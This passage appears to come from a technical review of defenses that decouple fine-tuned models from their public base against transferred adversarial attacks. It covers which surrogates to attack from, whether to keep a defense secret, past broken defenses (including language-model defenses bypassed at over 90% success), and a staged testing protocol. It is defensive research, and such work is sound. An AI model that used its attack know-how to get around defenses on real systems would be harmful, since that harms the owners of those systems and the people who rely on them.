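*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the transfer of attacks between ordinary models to the non-robust features they share. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on these features, so an attack built on an adversarially trained surrogate has to change more robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that more robust features are also more universal, which would make attacks on them transfer to more models.

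A four-weight variant of the toy classifier shows when this helps. The first two coordinates are sturdy features and the last two are brittle. The ordinary surrogate has weights (1, 1, 2, −2), and the robust surrogate has weights (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The attacker makes a change of length 1 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. The table shows how much this change lowers the target's score.

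| Target | Weights | Attack from the ordinary surrogate | Attack from the robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same brittle features | (1, 1, 2, −2) | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary, brittle features reversed | (1, 1, −2, 2) | −1.90 (the score rises) | 1.41 |
| Robust | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 2.12 |

The ordinary surrogate works better than the robust one only when the target uses the brittle features in the same way, as a fine-tuned model often does with its base's features. Awad and colleagues saw this in closely related networks, where attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45% accuracy, while attacks from a robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%.

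A decoupled model is more like the target with reversed features. It resists attacks built on its base, but an unrelated robust model could still be a good surrogate. This may be why attacks built on public adversarially trained models were so effective against the shuffled-image classifier that Rusu and colleagues tested. An attacker can use such a surrogate without knowing anything about the defense.

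Against ordinary targets, too much robustness makes a surrogate worse. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted attacks on ResNet50 networks trained to resist changes of different total sizes. These are the success rates of their best attack on three ordinary targets:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at size 0.1 | Trained at size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
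| VGG16, a convolutional network | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

When the targets were adversarially trained, attacks from the ordinary surrogate failed, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak as a trade-off. An attack transfers better if the surrogate's gradient changes slowly from point to point and resembles the target's gradient. Adversarially training the surrogate improves the first property but weakens the second when the target is an ordinary model, so light training gives the best balance.

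This probably explains much of the disagreement about ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates against perturbations of only 2/255, while RobustBench ranks models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger perturbations in the second study may also have contributed.

In the first study, an attack called LGV made ordinary targets lose 85.9 points on CIFAR-10 even with a defended surrogate. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which may undo the defense. Without LGV, the average loss for ordinary targets attacked through defended surrogates would be 12.7 points instead of 20.9.

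Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between how robust a defended surrogate was and how often attacks built on it succeeded against defended targets. But they tested only ten defended surrogates, and the correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

### What an owner gains by not announcing a defense

Fenaux and colleagues also ask whether owners should reveal that a model is defended at all. They treat the decision as a game in which the owner chooses an ordinary or a defended target and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be high, and the owner wants it to be low. For VNI-FGSM, a multi-step gradient attack, the error rates on ImageNet were:

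| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate and the error rate will be 36.41%. An owner who says nothing can use an ordinary model with probability q, chosen so that both surrogates do equally well:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

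This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy saves the owner 0.34 points.

Keeping the defense secret helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The attacker loses little by not knowing about the defense, because the best strategy on ImageNet is to use a defended surrogate about 96% of the time. An attacker who can submit two versions of an image can make one with each kind of surrogate instead of choosing between them.

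Even this small benefit seems to come from clean accuracy. When the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate, ordinary targets make fewer errors than defended ones (34.84% against 36.41%), but they also make fewer on clean images (24.22% against 28.34%). The attack adds 10.62 points to the ordinary models' error rate and only 8.07 to the defended models'. If the game counted only added errors, the owner's best choice would always be a defended model, and the owner would lose nothing by announcing it. This remains true when the attacker can choose among all nine attacks.

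In the game, the only secret is whether the model has a defense. Hiding which of several defenses the owner uses could be more valuable. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing defenses might help, but they didn't test this.

### Design, key, data and weights

Security engineers have long warned against relying on a secret design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a good design can make it harder to attack, since attackers must first figure out how it works. They object to making secrecy the main protection because it can give owners a false sense of security.

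Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defense to keep a secret key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets two conditions for such a key. The owner must be able to replace it efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to learn anything about it. The secrets behind decoupling defenses meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Secret | How an attacker could get it or do without it | How the owner could replace it |
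|---|---|---|
| Design of the defense | Learn it from a publication or an employee, or try the known methods | Switch to a different defense |
| Key | Extract it from a device, or build attacks that work for many keys | Draw a new key and, for most of these defenses, retrain the model |
| Private data | Obtain a copy, or collect similar data | Usually impossible |
| Weights | Extract them from a device, or train a copy on the model's answers | Retrain the model |

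*The Taboo Trap* (2018), which describes a way to detect adversarial inputs, proposes changing the key in response to white-box attacks. If the key shuffles images, changing it requires fine-tuning the model again, and this helps only if attacks made against the old model fail against the new one. The guessed-key tests by MaungMaung and colleagues indicate when that would happen, because an attacker with a leaked model and its old key is in the same position as one who guessed the wrong key. A new key would probably have protected their fully fine-tuned models from the attack they used, but not their LoRA models with larger blocks.

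Private data is a poor secret for a defense to depend on because attackers may not need it, as the speech surrogates trained on public audiobooks showed. It is also hard to replace after a leak, for example when a hospital has tuned a model on its patients' scans.

Retraining a model with a new random seed after its weights leak may not help much either. In the Polish speech test, a surrogate that differed from the target only in its seed was nearly as useful to the attacker as the target's own weights, so attacks built on leaked weights would probably still have done most of their damage to a retrained model.

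### The case for secrecy and the record against it

Fenaux and colleagues, like PubDef's developers, argue that most owners can rule out white-box attacks by guarding the weights and can counter query attacks by limiting queries. White-box tests can overstate the danger, as PubDef's white-box accuracy of 0% does if the weights stay secret. Attackers also need time and computing to copy a defense or guess a key, which will discourage those with little to gain.

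An attack that takes one person a lot of computation may still be practical. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the difficulty of breaking a good cipher from that of an attack that needs a few days of GPU time. They wouldn't treat a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics cards could overcome it in 24 hours. By that standard, the computation needed to guess keys for PGP-Guard provides little security. Attackers can also share a finished surrogate, so only one of them has to build it.

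Estimates of the effort an attack takes also assume that the defense's developers found the best attack, which developers have often failed to do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one conference whose developers all claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The usual search for adversarial examples then fails even though the examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradients in other ways and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training, which was not among the seven, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

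By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nonetheless got past all 13 that they studied. Three of these cases are especially relevant to decoupling:

- An ensemble trained to be diverse had a reported accuracy of 48.4%. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%, and taking more steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of search brought it to 0%.
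- Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers. Accuracy was 63.4% against an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% against the developers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, it fell to 43.9%. The same model without the defense scored 42.5%, so almost all the apparent gain disappeared.
- Another defense classified images using features from VGG, a standard image network. An attack that matched those features to the features of a picture from another class succeeded every time. This is essentially the imitation attack that Wang and colleagues used on fine-tuned models.

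Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defense. This happens with the guessed-key attack on fully fine-tuned shuffled-image models.

Defenses for language models have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent ones, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although the papers introducing most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

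The failures of the image defenses in this record show that a developer's own adaptive attack is often too weak. This is a serious problem for decoupling, because the evidence for several decoupling defenses includes at most one adaptive attack. The failures don't prove that decoupling fails against an attacker without the weights, because most of the image defenses claimed to resist white-box attackers, and many decoupling defenses claim less.

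### A fair test for decoupling

A fair test would give the attacker more knowledge and access at each stage. The test below adapts recommendations by Carlini and colleagues to models with a public base.

| The attacker has | What to run |
|---|---|
| Public models only | Attacks on the base, on a robust public model, and on several public models together |
| The defense method | Attacks on a copy of the defended model, trained first on similar data and then on the private data |
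| The method and more computing | Attacks on several copies with different guessed keys or random seeds, following their average gradient |
| A limited number of queries as well | The best attack so far, refined using the target's answers, and a query attack that starts from the clean input |
| The weights | A white-box attack on the complete defense, first without the key and then with it |

Carlini and colleagues warn that if an attack works for a moderate number of random choices, it often works for the rest, however many there are. In the test with several copies, a tester should therefore keep adding copies until the success rate stops rising. The query limit should match what the owner can enforce. Query attacks that need more than 100,000 queries are not unusual, so surviving 1,000 is little evidence of security if the owner can't stop an attacker from sending more.

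An attacker who knows more can still use every weaker attack, so the accuracy reported at each level of knowledge should count an image as a failure if any attack from that level or an earlier one fools the model. Suppose attacks from the base fool the model on 200 of 1,000 images, attacks from a copy fool it on 150, and 100 images are in both groups. At least one attack then succeeds on 250 images, so accuracy against an attacker who knows the method is 75%. Reporting only the attack from the copy would give 85%, which would wrongly suggest that knowing the defense makes the attacker weaker. The 75% assumes that the attacker can submit both versions of each image. An attacker who has only one try and can't tell which version will work does best by always using the attack from the base, which leaves accuracy at 80%.

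The test also needs controls. An undefended model, fine-tuned from the same base with the same data and amount of training, shows how much of the resistance comes from the defense. Random noise of the same size as the attack's changes shows how many errors are unrelated to the base. For keyed defenses, the tester should first run the attack with the correct key and the weights. If it fails even then, the attack may be broken, so its failure with a guessed key isn't evidence that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of search steps to check that the attack doesn't improve.

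Comparing the defended model with the ordinary one at each level of attacker knowledge separates decoupling from general robustness. Nafez and colleagues ran enough of these tests on Whisper-Medium in Polish for a rough comparison. Under attacks built on the base model, their full defense lowered the word error rate by 62.5 points. The reduction shrank by 24.4 points when the attacker repeated the defense with the private data, and by another 8.9 when the attacker had the weights. General robustness accounts for at least the remaining 29.2 points, since the ordinary model would do no better under a white-box attack than under one from the base. Attacks that use several defended copies or query the target might reduce the protection that remains when the weights are secret.
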